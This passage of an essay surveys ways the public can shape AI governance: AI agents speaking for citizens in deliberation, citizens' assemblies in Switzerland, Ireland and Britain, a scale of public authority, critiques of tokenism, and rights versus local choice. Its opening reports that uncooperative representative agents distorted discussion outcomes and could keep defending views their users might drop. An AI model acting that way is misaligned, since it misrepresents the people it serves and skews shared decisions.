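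The other speakers were AI agents, so the experiment can't show how sending an agent compares with talking to other citizens. People were evenly split when the researchers asked which of those they would prefer. Participants changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent represented them, by 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that a person who isn't in the discussion can't reconsider her views during it, so her agent may keep defending a position she would have dropped.

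People whose agents were less cooperative were more favourable to being represented by an agent, and one participant complained that "my agent was steamrolled". So the uncooperative behaviour that distorts the outcome is also something people want in a representative. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that others could manipulate the process. Limiting how much each agent can say might help, but the researchers haven't tested this. They recommend using agents to extend public input, not replace it.

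### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly takes far more of its members' time, but they meet each other and can change their minds. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 of them offered to attend. The organisers then drew 40 people by lot, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

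The adjustment only partly worked. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered the survey, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. In a group this small, that gap amounts to about one person. A bigger worry is that only about one in ten people answered the letter, and the organisers suspect the technical subject put some people off.

Members heard from experts and two members of the Swiss parliament, then identified eight groups of issues and narrowed them to five through debate. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted on which to keep, and edited the text together on a large screen. The organisers count 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

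The assembly used discussion to narrow its disagreements and votes to settle the rest. Its report prints the winning proposals but not the vote counts or the arguments of those who lost. A legislator can't tell whether the levy passed by 38 votes to 2 or by 21 to 19. She would also have to choose the rate and decide how to prove that AI had caused a job loss, so the levy isn't yet a governance target.

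The assembly had no authority over policy, and no official has to adopt its proposals or explain why not. A university organised it, and its report calls the proposals "a working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection.

Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology. Its first interim report proposed one for "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026. The government would have to set up the assembly, which would advise rather than decide. Such advice can still influence Irish law. An earlier assembly recommended liberalising the country's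 abortion law, and voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly that would give the British public a say in decisions about AI. A permanent body could return to a question as the technology changed and check what ministers had done with its earlier advice. But the university's announcement doesn't say whether ministers would have to follow that advice or even reply to it. The proposal came from a one-day event for 99 people, many of them from government, the health service, finance and universities, so it is evidence of interest among people who work on these issues, not of public demand.

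### How much power the public gets

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale for comparing how much authority such processes have. The scale was partly inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine. It describes how much control has passed from a company or government to a democratic process.

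| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company or government asks for it |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it on grounds or by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically, for example whenever a company plans to release a new model |
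| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's public constitution arguably belongs there too. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing in advance how it would merge, reword and reject the public's statements. The Swiss assembly barely reaches level 1, because its advice went to a government that hadn't asked for it.

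A high level doesn't make a process representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Binding a government to the decisions of a badly informed group could also be worse than letting the group advise. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the resources required. By that standard, the public has a stronger claim to decide when a company may release a dangerous model than to decide how its chatbot greets people.

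Critics have complained that level 1 can be just for show. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder. She put consultation on the fourth rung and called it tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they like. Mona Sloane and her colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning, warning of "participation-washing". Abeba Birhane and her colleagues argued in 2022 that organisations can co-opt participation, and that it matters who benefits most from it. Mushkani (2026) draws on all three in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* to warn that participation becomes tokenism when organisers consult people after making the core decisions.

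The charge fits some of the AI projects well. A company that chooses the questions, interprets the answers and decides which to adopt can present almost any result as public input. Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice, that taking on too much at once can backfire, and that comparing a project with what came before is more useful than comparing it with an ideal. They add that a public scale helps outsiders notice when a company overstates how democratic it is. Advice can also have real effects. Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released, though the company chose which clause to use.

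The argument from practice is convincing for a first attempt, but it weakens each time a company runs another advisory forum and keeps the same control. Publishing reasons for rejecting advice would be an easy improvement, because it would let participants check whether anyone considered what they said while leaving the authority free to refuse. Level 2 goes further, because an authority that has already listed its grounds for a veto can't add new grounds when it dislikes the result.

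### Arrangements that avoid a single ranking

Giving the public more power doesn't settle how to rank safety against privacy, and Arrow's theorem limits how well any voting procedure can combine people's conflicting rankings. But many decisions don't need a complete ranking. A government can restrict when officials may combine people's judgements, and make the decisions they still reach this way easier to challenge and reverse.

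Mushkani's *The urban right to AI* (2026), a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, proposes rules of this kind. A city would keep a public *value register* that separates the qualities people largely agree about from those they dispute. Officials could use the agreed qualities as benchmarks, but they would have to show how groups differ on the disputed ones and hold a discussion before relying on a score. A *disagreement log* would record who dissented and why.

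Mushkani's studies in Montreal give some reasons for this. Residents who rated photographs of streets agreed more about some clearly visible features than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but other disagreements remained. In another exercise, residents compared images from an AI model trained on local preferences with images from the original model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the locally trained model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A city that dropped the neutral answers could report that 70% favoured the locally trained model, although only a third of all judgements favoured it. The groups of residents were small. Officials would still have to decide how much agreement is enough for a benchmark, but they would have to do so in public, before they knew which policy the decision favoured.

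The thesis also proposes letting residents challenge a system's results and requiring the city to reauthorise the system when its purpose changes or disputes persist. Review dates help with value conflicts because the people who lose a decision know when they can reopen it. Ovadya and colleagues suggest, for example, that a public decision could bind a company for two years. But a company may delay investing until it knows whether the rule will be renewed, or wait for the rule to expire.

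Rights and local variation can also reduce the need for a single ranking of values. Live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, is a good test of both. Some residents care most about catching violent offenders. Others object to the police scanning everyone, or fear that the software will pick out the wrong person. If 20,000 people pass the cameras each day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, there will be 20 false alarms a day.

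A right can limit what the majority may choose. Parliament could bar the police from arresting anyone based on a match alone, and give anyone they stop the right to see the reason and appeal. Nobody would have to decide how many arrests of innocent people are worth accepting to catch one offender, because the law would rule out that use of the system. The protection would also hold if the errors fell mostly on a small minority that would lose any vote.

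But this right wouldn't satisfy a resident who objects to the scanning itself. She wants a broader right to walk through town without being identified, which would ban the cameras. Her opponents could reply that victims of crime have a right to protection. A court or parliament would then have to settle the same conflict of values by deciding where each right ends. Rights work best here for ruling out abuses that nearly everyone rejects, and they leave open the choice between the remaining policies.

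Local variation can deal with part of that choice. Suppose two towns have 100 voters each. In Northtown, 70 want the cameras and 30 don't, and in Southtown the numbers are reversed. A single national rule disappoints 100 people whether it allows the cameras or bans them. If each town decides for itself, 60 people are disappointed.

Those 60 include the 30 people in Northtown who must walk past cameras they oppose. A national right against arrest on a match alone would protect them from the worst consequences. If Ruth lived in Southtown and worked in Northtown, her own town's vote wouldn't keep the police from scanning her every morning. Local choice is still reasonable for cameras, because most of their effects are felt nearby. It would be a poor way to decide whether a company may openly release a powerful AI model, because a model that only Northtown had voted to allow could harm anyone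 in Southtown.
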